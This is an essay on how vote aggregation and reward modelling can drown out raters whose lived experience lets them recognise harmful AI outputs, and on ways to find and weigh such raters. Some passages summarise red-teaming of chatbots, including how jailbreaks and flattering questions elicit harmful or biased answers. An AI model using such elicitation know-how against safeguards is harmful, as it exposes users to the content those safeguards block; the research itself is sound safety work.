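$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

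If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% with 101. If each has a 40% chance, the figures are about 35% and 2%, so a single voter does better than any larger group.

The reliability of a majority vote depends on how often raters are right about the kind of item in question, which can be far from their overall accuracy. Suppose one answer in a hundred is bad, and an outsider approves 95% of the good answers but catches only 10% of the bad ones. This outsider is right about 94% of the time overall, but $p$ is only 0.1 on the bad answers, so adding more raters like this one makes the majority more likely to be wrong about them.

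In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that such theorems assume an objectively correct answer, so they don't apply to differences in taste. They also argue that voters' competence and their independence are in tension. In labelling, for example, shared guidelines can make raters more accurate while giving them all the same blind spot. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but defend the more modest one that larger groups are more reliable. Even the modest conclusion fails for items that most raters get wrong.

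### Two insiders among ten raters

Suppose ten raters judge a bad answer. Two are insiders, who each recognise the failure with probability 0.8, and eight are outsiders, who each recognise it with probability 0.1. A majority needs six flags, so even if both insiders object, at least four outsiders have to join them. Adding up the cases in which two, one or neither of the insiders object gives

$$0.64 \times 0.00502 + 0.32 \times 0.00043 + 0.04 \times 0.00002 \approx 0.0034$$

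The majority therefore flags the answer about 0.3% of the time, or about 0.02% with twenty raters in the same proportions.

Suppose the developer instead flags an answer whenever either insider objects. Both insiders miss the problem 4% of the time, so this rule catches 96% of such failures. The majority rule failed with the same votes because it counted eight approvals from people who couldn't see the problem as evidence that there was none.

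But insiders also make mistakes. Suppose each flags 5% of good answers, and 1% of all answers are bad. Out of 10,000 answers, the rule flags 96 of the 100 bad ones. It also flags 9.75% of the 9,900 good ones, or about 965. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, because good answers far outnumber bad ones.

Other rules strike a different balance. The table assumes that outsiders also flag 5% of good answers and that all the raters' mistakes are independent:

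| Rule for flagging an answer | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least six of ten raters object | 0.3% | almost none | 92% |
| Either insider objects | 96% | 9.8% | 9% |
| Both insiders object | 64% | 0.3% | 72% |
| Any two of ten raters object | 83% | 8.6% | 9% |

A developer who treated every objection by an insider as final would discard ten good answers for each bad one. The same objections are very useful as a reason to look again, because they narrow 10,000 answers to about 1,060 that contain nearly all the failures. Requiring both insiders to object makes most flags correct but misses a third of the failures. These flags would be less accurate than in the table if both insiders tended to misread the same phrases.

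The last rule in the table is attractive because the developer doesn't need to know who the insiders are. Lowering the threshold from six objections to two raises the share of failures caught from almost nothing to 83%. Wang and colleagues found a few datasets that already set their own threshold this way.

### Removing raters who disagree

Quality control removes some insiders before they can vote. Wang and colleagues found ten crowdsourced datasets whose creators selected annotators partly by measures such as past approval rate, and others whose creators treated disagreement as a sign of poor quality.

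To see what this does to insiders, suppose the same ten raters label 1,000 answers. 100 are openly bad, and each rater catches 90% of them. Another 100 are bad because of a cue that insiders catch 80% of the time and outsiders 10%. The other 800 are good, and each rater wrongly flags 5% of them. The majority label is correct for nearly all the good and openly bad answers, but wrong for nearly all those with a cue.

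| | Each insider | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the majority label | 13% | 6% |
| Is actually wrong | 7% | 14% |

A project that dropped every rater who disagreed with the majority more than 10% of the time would lose both insiders and keep all eight outsiders, who make twice as many mistakes. Agreement among the rest would rise, so the project would seem to have improved.

Raters may also change their behaviour to avoid having their judgements discarded. Munir and colleagues describe workers who put aside their own cultural knowledge and guess what the client wants, because they may not get paid otherwise. An insider who finds that objecting lowers their approval rate has good reason to stop. Munir and colleagues also cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities while preparing the data, by dropping categories that contained few people.

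### Estimating reliability from agreement

A less drastic method keeps all the raters but gives some votes more weight. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) calls Crowd-Kit the most popular label aggregation toolkit on GitHub. Crowd-Kit's Worker Agreement with Aggregate method weights raters by how often they match the pooled label. The toolkit also includes a more sophisticated algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

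The Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates which answers are bad and how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, without knowing either in advance. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that it repeats:

1. Use the current guess about which answers are bad to estimate each rater's error rates.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be bad.

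For a label with two values, the second step is

$$\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{safe})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_{m} \frac{P(v_m \mid \text{bad})}{P(v_m \mid \text{safe})}$$

where $\pi$ is the estimated share of bad answers and $v_m$ is the vote of rater $m$. Multiplying the votes in this way is valid only if raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the algorithm's key assumption.

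One round on the batch of 1,000 answers starts from the majority labels, which count the 100 openly bad answers as bad and the other 900 as safe. Each insider has flagged 120 of the answers labelled safe, 80 of them correctly, so the algorithm gives each insider a false alarm rate of 13.3%. Each outsider has flagged only 50 and gets a rate of 5.6%. All ten raters caught 90% of the answers labelled bad. Because the insiders noticed more failures, an insider's flag now multiplies the odds that an answer is bad by 0.9/0.133, or 6.75, which is less than half the 16.2 for an outsider's flag.

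Now take an answer that both insiders flag and all eight outsiders approve. Each outsider's approval multiplies the odds by about 0.106, so the odds that the answer is bad are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 6.75^2 \times 0.106^8 \approx 0.00000008$$

The algorithm keeps the label "safe", and further rounds barely change the result. But about 95% of the answers with that pattern of votes in this batch are bad.

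Even the correct error rates would not solve the problem. Insiders actually catch 85% of bad answers and outsiders 50%, and both wrongly flag 5% of good ones. With these rates and the true share of bad answers, the formula gives the answer a 30% chance of being bad. The remaining error comes from assuming that the overseers' mistakes are independent. The outsiders all missed the failure for the same reason, but the formula counts their approvals as eight separate pieces of evidence.

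GLAD, a related method that also estimates each item's difficulty, has a similar limitation. It gives each rater a single ability score for all items, so it can't represent someone who is good at spotting open insults but bad at spotting coded ones.

Dawid-Skene often works well when annotators make mistakes independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were adversarial. With seven labels per item, Dawid-Skene scored 0.970 and majority vote scored 0.910. Dawid-Skene still scored higher when mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, and when errors depended on an item's true class.

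The algorithm can also find a few experts in a crowd of people who guess. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives an example in which the experts nearly always answer correctly and the others answer at random, so anyone who keeps agreeing with other people is probably an expert. With a standpoint gap, the outsiders also keep agreeing with one another, and they outnumber the insiders. According to *WISE* (2025), Dawid-Skene gives less weight to people who answer randomly and more to those who consistently match the majority.

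### Preference learning as a Borda count

Developers who collect pairwise preferences may never hold an explicit vote, but training a single reward model on many people's choices has a similar effect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks answers by their *Borda count*:

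$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$. The Borda count is the average probability that an answer wins a comparison.

A reward model trained in this way can give too little weight to how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant helps American students apply to college. Its users say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which supports students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a small inconvenience but may leave poorer students unaware of a way to afford college.

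The veterans' dinner shows the same effect. Outsiders choose to seat the extra guest at the small table about 60% of the time, and insiders almost never do. If one comparison in ten comes from an insider, the small table wins about 54% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it above the extra chair. But on average, raters value the small table at only $0.9 \times 1.4 + 0.1 \times (-8.8) = 0.38$, and the extra chair at 1.

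*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda counts can reject an answer that beats every other answer head to head. Suppose the comparisons include a third suggestion, to turn the guest away. The outsiders prefer the small table, then the extra chair, then turning the guest away. The insiders put the extra chair first and the small table last. If 60% of raters are outsiders and everyone chooses consistently, the small table beats both alternatives by 60% to 40%. But the extra chair has the higher Borda count, because everyone prefers it to turning the guest away. It wins whenever more than a third of the raters are insiders. So whether an insult outranks a harmless answer may depend on which other answers the developer includes.

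Raters can exploit this by ranking an acceptable answer last to help their favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover average values from comparisons alone, so a better way to process the same comparisons would not fully solve the problem either. To do better, a developer needs further information, such as who made each choice or how strongly they felt about it.

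### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, half of them women and a quarter of them Black. The system randomly selects raters who fit that description, predicts their labels and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result.

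They tested jury learning on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, which use a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model's predictions of individual ratings were wrong by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. For Black raters, jury learning reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the raters' groups but not which individual was rating had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This fits Martinez's findings on disagreement within racial groups.

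Gordon and colleagues then asked people who moderate online communities to design juries. In the sixteen juries they analysed, non-white people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share in the original data. On average, the juries reversed the standard model's classification of about 14% of comments. Raters had disagreed more about these comments than about the rest.

The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but without an independent answer key, it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who chose racist jurors would get a racist classifier. The method also averages the jurors' ratings, so two insiders on a jury of twelve could still be outweighed by the other ten.

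A developer can vary the jury by subject, for instance by giving women more seats when a post contains the hashtag #MeToo. This works when the text shows whose experience is relevant, but if a call summary gets "I'm after paying the bill" wrong, nothing in it shows that the caller speaks Irish English. The model also predicts jurors' reactions only from what it has learned from real jurors. If no wheelchair user has rated an answer about heavy bags, the model has to guess how one would react to the rucksack.

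Jury learning has had mixed results in later comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested it against several other methods on five datasets. It often came second but did much worse on the toxicity data, the same collection Gordon and colleagues had used. This may be because jury learning relies heavily on knowing individual raters, and only 40% of the toxicity raters appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. Xu and colleagues' own model, which sends each item through different subnetworks depending on the rater's demographics, had the lowest error for every group on toxicity, but a language model did better on the safety of chatbot conversations.

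Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, predicted individual raters' labels for hate speech and toxicity. A model trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 0.415 for hate speech and 0.486 for toxicity. Their best model, which also used a combination of each rater's demographic characteristics, scored 0.725 and 0.645. Earlier work on the same toxicity data found no benefit from demographics, but it considered only one characteristic at a time. All these scores measure how well a model predicts raters' labels, so a model could score very well by reproducing the mistakes of raters without lived experience.

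### Predicting how the group concerned would react

Jury learning leaves the choice of jurors to the developer, who may not know whom to choose. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates that choice for posts that may insult a group. One model predicts which group a post targets. Another predicts how offensive each rater would find the post, based on the rater's demographics and answers to a short survey. The system then combines the predictions for raters who belong to the targeted group.

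On the same toxicity data, this reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points. On posts that members of the group found at least somewhat offensive, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80. The system can therefore find posts where the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority and send them to a person.

The weakest part is identifying the group. In a check of 100 posts, the model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. The posts where it missed a group most often targeted people because of their race. Coded insults are presumably among the hardest cases, and insiders' knowledge matters most for them. Prediction accuracy also varied by rater. The average error was below 0.66 points for conservative raters and above 1.24 for liberal raters and for those who called religion somewhat important.

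Many standpoint gaps, like the one in the rucksack answer, don't involve an insult to anyone. For these, a developer would have to ask "whose life does this advice affect?" instead of "whom does this insult?" Fleisig, Abebe and Klein did not test that change. They warn against using predicted opinions instead of recruiting members of the group, and suggest using the predictions to decide where to collect more labels from those members.

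Whether a rater thought toxic posts were a problem predicted their ratings about as well as their race did. Combining that opinion and race with the kinds of social media the rater used worked about as well as the full set of demographic questions, which makes the method less intrusive.

### Training on all the labels

A developer can also avoid choosing a winner by training on the share of raters who flagged an answer, as some perspectivists do. A model usually learns to predict these *soft labels* by minimising

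$$L = -\left[\, q \log \hat{q} + (1-q) \log (1-\hat{q}) \,\right]$$

where $q$ is the actual share and $\hat{q}$ is the prediction. The loss is lowest when the two are equal.

In the ten-rater example, a bad answer gets 2.4 flags on average and a good one gets 0.5. Majority labels record both as safe, while soft labels of 24% and 5% preserve the difference. But a political joke that about a quarter of people dislike could also get a soft label of 24%. Gordon and colleagues object that a share shows only how many people disagree, when a developer usually also needs to know who they are and why they disagree.

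*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) gives some evidence that these disagreements are more than careless reading. It studied the HateXplain dataset, whose raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts near the boundary between hateful and offensive, the highlights of raters who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of raters who chose the same label (an average of 0.586 compared with 0.568, on a scale from 0 to 1). Raters who disagreed may have understood the words differently or had different thresholds for calling something hateful. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, the study can't separate these explanations.

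Other methods preserve each rater's pattern of labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) treats each rater's labels as a separate task within one model. Zhang and Çöltekin found that this kind of model had an F1 score of 0.608 on hate speech, which was better than majority labels but worse than models that also used demographics. They think a separate output for each rater needs more data than crowdwork provides, because many crowdworkers label only about twenty items each.

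*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each cluster instead of each person. This outperformed both majority labels and separate models for each rater, with less computation. The method seems well suited to failures that people recognize through lived experience, because raters with that experience who flagged the same items could end up in a cluster together without anyone asking about their backgrounds. A developer would still have to find out whether a small cluster had noticed a real failure or just had unusual tastes.

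Siththaranjan and colleagues apply a similar idea to reward models. Their version predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, so a developer can choose answers whose worst likely score is still acceptable. They trained it on a mixture of choices about helpfulness and choices about harmlessness, without labelling which was which, and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. One version of the new model did so for 13.4% when it scored answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

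The hidden difference in that test was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method can recover what insiders know. Caution could help the wheelchair user, because a few very low scores would count heavily against the rucksack. But it could harm the sheep farmer who wants a direct answer about putting down an injured ewe, because low scores from a few outsiders who found that answer callous could lead to the padded one being chosen instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

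### Answers that are more popular than people expect

In one experiment, most people said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this usually also know that many others don't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a voting rule that uses this knowledge about others. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

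Those who said yes about Philadelphia expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" answers was therefore very high, and the actual share fell short of it, which made "no" the "surprisingly popular" answer. Asking people how confident they were would not have helped, because both sides were about equally confident.

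Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art results resemble the ten-rater example. An average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work in the right price range, but the majority of professionals valued it at more than $30,000 only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

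None of these tests used harm labels, so how well the rule would work for AI oversight is unknown. Suppose both insiders flag an answer and all eight outsiders approve it. The outsiders expect 5% of raters to object, and the insiders expect 20%. The actual share, 20%, exceeds the average prediction of 8%, so the rule correctly flags the answer.

This works only if the insiders realise that other people will miss the problem. The former gang members who worked with Frey and colleagues found it hard to tell which parts of their knowledge other people shared. If the two insiders think the cue is obvious and expect 90% of raters to object, the average prediction rises to 22%, and the bad answer passes.

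Small panels create a further problem when failures are rare. If one rater on a panel of ten flags a good answer by mistake and the others expected 5% to object, the mistaken objection is surprisingly popular. If ten raters each independently flag 5% of good answers, at least one will object to about 40% of good answers, and the rule could flag all of those. A developer would need larger panels or a rule that objections must exceed the prediction by some margin. Raters could also manipulate the result by giving false predictions, though Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme that rewards honest predictions.

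*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the rule to rankings, which are closer to the preferences that developers use to train reward models. In the paper's experiments, even a little information about people's predictions helped the rule outperform ordinary voting methods. A developer could try the rule on harm labels by adding only one question to the rating form that asks how many of the other raters will flag the answer.

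## Detecting the gap, choosing whom to ask and when to defer

No voting rule can catch a failure when nobody on the panel objects. If none of ten raters has used a manual wheelchair, all ten will probably approve the rucksack answer, and their labels will look like those for any good answer. The developer could recruit a wheelchair user, but would first need a reason to think of it. A team can't list the failures it doesn't recognise, so it has to look for them indirectly.

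### Predicting where insiders and outsiders disagree

One method starts from a small sample that both groups have labelled. Patton and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which of their Chicago tweets the students and the insiders would label differently. They gave the model the 500 most common words and emojis, nine things visible in the pictures (including handguns, hand gestures, tattoos and money), or both. To imitate a project in progress, they trained it on the first few tweets the raters had labelled and tested it on the rest.

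After 50 tweets, the version that used only the pictures had an F1 score of about 0.55. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's warnings that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of disagreements that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A program that guessed using only how common disagreements were would have scored about 0.25. Adding the words made the predictions worse because the model learned coincidences from the first tweets.

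Suppose the model's precision and recall were both 0.55. About 450 of the remaining 1,800 tweets would be disputed. The model would select 450 tweets, about 250 of them disputed, whereas a random 450 would include only about 110. The insiders would see more than twice as many disputed tweets in the same time, but they would never see about 200 others. Patton and colleagues suggest using the insiders' labels for the selected tweets to train other raters.

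The model can only use what people have recorded about each item. Annotators had marked the nine features in every picture, and the list happened to include hand gestures but not handmade prison cards, so the model couldn't learn that the cards mattered. A rough feature can still be enough. If wheelchair users often object to answers that mention wheelchairs, a model could send them the rucksack answer even if nobody had listed bags as a feature. But the developer still has to find wheelchair users to label the first 50 answers, so the method is better at tracing a gap that someone already suspects than at discovering a new one.

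### Letting raters say that they can't judge

A simpler method is to give raters a way to decline an item. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English social media comments, and included "I do not understand this message" as a possible answer. Women chose it 5% of the time and men 3%, and people aged 50 or over chose it slightly more often than younger people.

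The regional differences are harder to explain. People in North America chose this answer 6% of the time and people in Sub-Saharan Africa 2%, although North Americans presumably understand English comments at least as well. People may differ in how willing they are to admit confusion, or those who know a language well may notice more often that they are missing a reference. In the second case, the raters who most need the option would use it least.

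Davani and colleagues left these answers out of their later analysis, but they warn that discarding them, as many projects do, removes more responses from some groups than from others. A developer could instead count them, because a comment that many raters decline to judge is a good one to show to insiders.

Raters also skip items for reasons that have nothing to do with experience. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an annotator who couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game. Her colleagues weren't sure either, and she was advised to skip it because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. To identify skips that do reflect a lack of experience, a developer could offer a button that says "I lack the experience to judge this", pay raters the same when they use it, and leave those items out of their accuracy scores.

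Even a well-designed button records only the doubts that raters have. The rater who approved the rucksack had none.

### Comments that don't fit the form

Raters may notice a problem that the form has no category for. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 optional comments that 637 people left while judging 1,000 AI-generated images. The form asked whether each image was biased, sexual or violent. The people and images were apparently the same as in Rastogi and colleagues' study.

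Many comments described reactions that these categories don't cover. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, many of them about images that raters had marked as not harmful. Some raters worried about particular people, for instance that an image might be traumatic for women who had been sexually harassed at work. Others were disturbed by distorted faces, which a developer would probably see as a technical fault. Some found an image harmless but objected to the request that had produced it.

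A third of the raters left no comments, while 90 people left more than 20 each. To find common themes, Wang and colleagues started with the images that had the most comments and worked down. This suits their purpose, but it leaves objections that only one person raised until near the end. A developer looking for standpoint gaps should probably start with a lone comment on an image that everyone else approved. The comment may be mistaken, but unlike a label, it gives a reason that somebody can check.

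### Asking communities to test a system

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, discuss the criticism that companies' red teams favour developers' categories of harm over those that users might name. Opening a test to the public doesn't necessarily solve this. Any adult living in the United States could join one exercise they describe, and 457 people enrolled. But the organisers had already chosen what participants should look for: harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide.

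A challenge in Singapore gave participants more control. In late 2024 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in subjects such as linguistics and sociology. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the experts first agreed on the main kinds of bias in each country. India's priorities included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance.

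The experts then tested four language models by writing to them as ordinary users would. In half a day they collected 1,335 biased responses, 86.1% of them after a single message. Questions that sounded like compliments, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially effective at eliciting bias. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased responses, although IMDA notes that this partly reflects which languages the testers knew best.

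The summary doesn't report how many attempts failed, so these figures aren't failure rates. IMDA also had no comparison group of outsiders, who might have found many of the same problems. IMDA's next challenge, the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), tested for leaks of private data instead, so it doesn't show whether the models have improved.

Community members can also help build datasets that developers reuse. Nine student volunteers labelled *AUTALIC* (2024), a collection of language that demeans autistic people. At least three described themselves as neurodivergent, but that term also covers conditions such as dyslexia, so it isn't clear how many were autistic. *Finding Trolls Under Bridges* (2022) matched raters to the task more closely. It hired two Irish, two Jewish and two Puerto Rican raters to label motifs, which are recurring figures or phrases with a special meaning,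 from their own cultures. The raters had a guide based on conversations with members of each culture and met weekly to settle disagreements.

### Complaints after release

Users find failures that testers don't look for. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations from three red-teaming projects with conversations that users of a chatbot had flagged. One group of conversations, about advice and recommendations, made up about 30% of those that users flagged but no more than 1.3% of those from any red-teaming project. This is partly because red teamers often had instructions to look for something else, such as hate speech, and because users also flag answers that are merely useless. Still, the rucksack answer and the seating plan are both advice, so this kind of red teaming would probably miss them.

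Complaints arrive late, and they come only from people who realise that the advice caused the problem. A man who has used a wheelchair for three weeks and tips over on a ramp may blame his own inexperience. A complaint also has to reach someone who understands it. A support worker who sees nothing wrong with the rucksack might close the case.

### How developers choose raters

A developer who suspects a gap has to decide whom to ask. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises a survey of 44 machine learning practitioners and interviews with 16. Most of those surveyed agreed that rater diversity affects dataset quality, but few acted on this when recruiting. They often chose raters by language or location, and rarely considered experience. Many relied on outside platforms that told them little about the raters, and privacy rules limited what they could ask. Some also believed that their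 tasks had definite answers and that training could make raters objective.

Developers who do consider background often use an identity proxy, a demographic category that stands in for lived experience. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding demographic information to a model that predicted individual raters' toxicity labels did not significantly improve its predictions. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a person behaves like the average member of their group. Zhang and Çöltekin later had more success by combining several characteristics. But Munir and colleagues report that in a 2025 study, also led by Orlikowski, a rater's own earlier judgements were a much better guide than demographics.

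A category that does little to predict the labels a person gives is unlikely to be a good guide to what they know. Even screening questions can miss relevant experience. In Munir and colleagues' study, twelve people rated posts about religion after the platform's filters had classed them as lacking the relevant experience, but five said they had direct personal experience of the topic.

A difference between group averages may have little to do with recognising harm to one's own group. In the image study, women's average rating for harm to themselves was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 4, and men's was 0.77. The difference hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related images to test whether these explained it. Women may have had a lower threshold for calling any image harmful.

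Suppose a developer wants someone who will notice that a guest's chair has its back to the door, as a veteran who has patrolled streets might. If one veteran in four has done so, a panel of three chosen at random has a 42% chance ($0.75^3$) of including none of them. The developer could avoid this by asking veterans directly whether they have patrolled streets. A few test items could help check their answers, but only for cues that somebody has already explained.

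### Matching raters to the group concerned

A demographic category is more useful when the output is about that category. In STAR, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules across 8,360 conversations. If an attack targeted a gender or ethnic group, members of that group usually judged whether it had succeeded. For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues also had outsiders judge some of these conversations.

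Insiders judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For the rule against stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the separate figures are safer to use.)

The two groups also seemed to object to different things, so the insiders may not simply have been stricter. Insiders objected more often to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes, the kind that testers in Singapore found easy to produce. Outsiders objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they seemed more willing to accept a response because it contained a disclaimer. These impressions come from reading a sample of the conversations.

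About 83% of the conversations in this comparison were judged by only one of the two groups, so differences between the conversations could explain some of the difference between the groups' judgements. STAR also had no answer key to check those judgements against. Attackers who belonged to the targeted group didn't succeed significantly more or less often than other attackers, so the experience that may help people recognise an insult doesn't seem to help them provoke one from a chatbot.

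When two raters' answers were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third rater with matching demographics read their explanations and gave a separate verdict. These arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. The procedure preserves one rater's strong objection that a vote might have overridden, but no third rater is brought in if both raters miss the problem.

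### The case for deferring to insiders

Deferring to insiders means adopting their verdict even when their reasons haven't convinced you. The argument from knowledge has three premises: insiders are more likely to be right about certain outputs, developers can find these insiders, and the ones they find know what other people with the experience know. If these premises are true and the insiders agree that an output is bad, an outsider who overrules them will usually be wrong.

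How much more accurate insiders are than outsiders depends on the question. If Tilton is right that outsiders can learn much of what insiders know, then outsiders have less reason to defer as they learn.

Insiders are hard to find, and those whom developers do find may differ from the rest. In a 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that people usually defer to members of a marginalised group who are already in the room. Whatever got them there, such as a good education, often separates them from the people outside. A university that defers to a Black professor, for example, may learn little about what Black families in a poor neighbourhood need. Táíwò also thinks deference can let people hand over responsibilities they should share.

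Rating platforms select people too. Díaz and colleagues cite research that online crowds in poorer countries over-represent educated young men of high social standing. They also report that many people take up crowdwork because health problems or disabilities mean they can only work from home. So a platform may have plenty of disabled raters, but mostly those who can work at a screen, and none in the middle of a severe migraine. Approval-rate filters can also keep insiders out. Munir and colleagues accepted only raters with an approval rate of at least 95%.

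Táíwò's objection matters most when a developer wants to know what a whole group needs or prefers. It matters less for the rucksack question, where one person who knows the answer is enough. A disabled rater with a degree and a quiet home office may have little else in common with the man doing his shopping, but can know just as well how a heavy bag affects a wheelchair.

Insiders also disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected toxicity ratings of chatbot responses to gender-related prompts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women, the same as among men, so an instruction to defer to women would often give no clear answer. Following the majority can repeat the original problem on a smaller scale. If two veterans who kept accounts at a depot see nothing wrong with the chair, they will outvote the one who patrolled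 streets. Asking each person for their reasons may reveal that one of them has more relevant experience, or that they just want different things. In the second case, an assistant could ask the soldier where he would like to sit.

Another argument for deference is based on legitimacy. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that communities' judgements of offence against them are more legitimate, as well as better informed. People who bear the consequences of a decision arguably deserve a say in it even if somebody else could predict those consequences better. This is a good reason to include them, but it rarely gives them sole authority. A rule about posts on immigration, for example, affects both immigrants and people who want to argue for less immigration. Legitimacy also makes Táíwò's point more pressing, since someone who speaks for a group should represent it.

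### What it costs insiders

Deferring to people can create a lot of work for them. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people who work on or campaign about technology. One was the only woman of colour on a team that made virtual reality software, which showed users a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that worked with one hand. She first cited papers on the benefits of diversity, then explained how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. The team replied that nobody had asked for this, and made the hands grey.

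Her colleagues could see that the hands were white and had heard why she minded, so this probably wasn't a standpoint gap. They seem to have understood the objection and given it a low priority. But she had to do all the work of justifying it, and she worried that they would dismiss her view as a quirk of her identity. An insider on the team achieves little if she has to find academic papers before anyone will listen, and next time she may say nothing. Widder also describes an engineer, the only woman on her team, who once worked out how to complete the steps for releasing a product, including the ethics paperwork. After that, her colleagues always left those steps to her.

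Raters who object have even less protection. Díaz and colleagues cite estimates that crowdworkers earn a median of about $2 an hour and do 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour. Some have to look at violent or sexual material, which may be hardest for insiders to bear, and sign agreements that forbid them to talk about it, even to get support.

Projects differ in what they offer participants. The annotators who checked scenarios for *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) agreed to work for acknowledgement instead of pay. The AUTALIC volunteers received mentoring and authorship. STAR paid people for their time at rates based on local living wages, and gave them breaks and ways to opt out. Paying by the hour removes an incentive to rush, which matters if the developer wants explanations as well as labels.

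### Deferring on cues but not on policy

A developer can defer to insiders on whether a cue is present and what it means, without deferring on what the system should do about it. In Chicago, an insider can say that a hand gesture in a picture expresses disrespect for a rival gang. Whether software should then alert an outreach worker or leave the post alone is a policy question that affects the whole neighbourhood, including the young man who posted the picture.

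The raters in STAR disagreed about how to read cues, such as whether a vague remark alludes to a particular group. They also disagreed about how to apply rules, such as whether a fictional story with harmful stereotypes breaks a rule against promoting them. That depends on what the rule is for, which belonging to the group doesn't settle. A form can have separate questions for the cue and the rule, although some words combine the two. Calling a remark "demeaning", for example, both interprets and condemns it.

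Policy questions call for a wider range of people, whose views developers then have to balance with those of experts. To study how to do this, Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used their ratings to train seven models. Training on every individual toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority rating and 0.039 for training only on responses where all the raters agreed. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all (0.229), so the larger amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the larger reduction.

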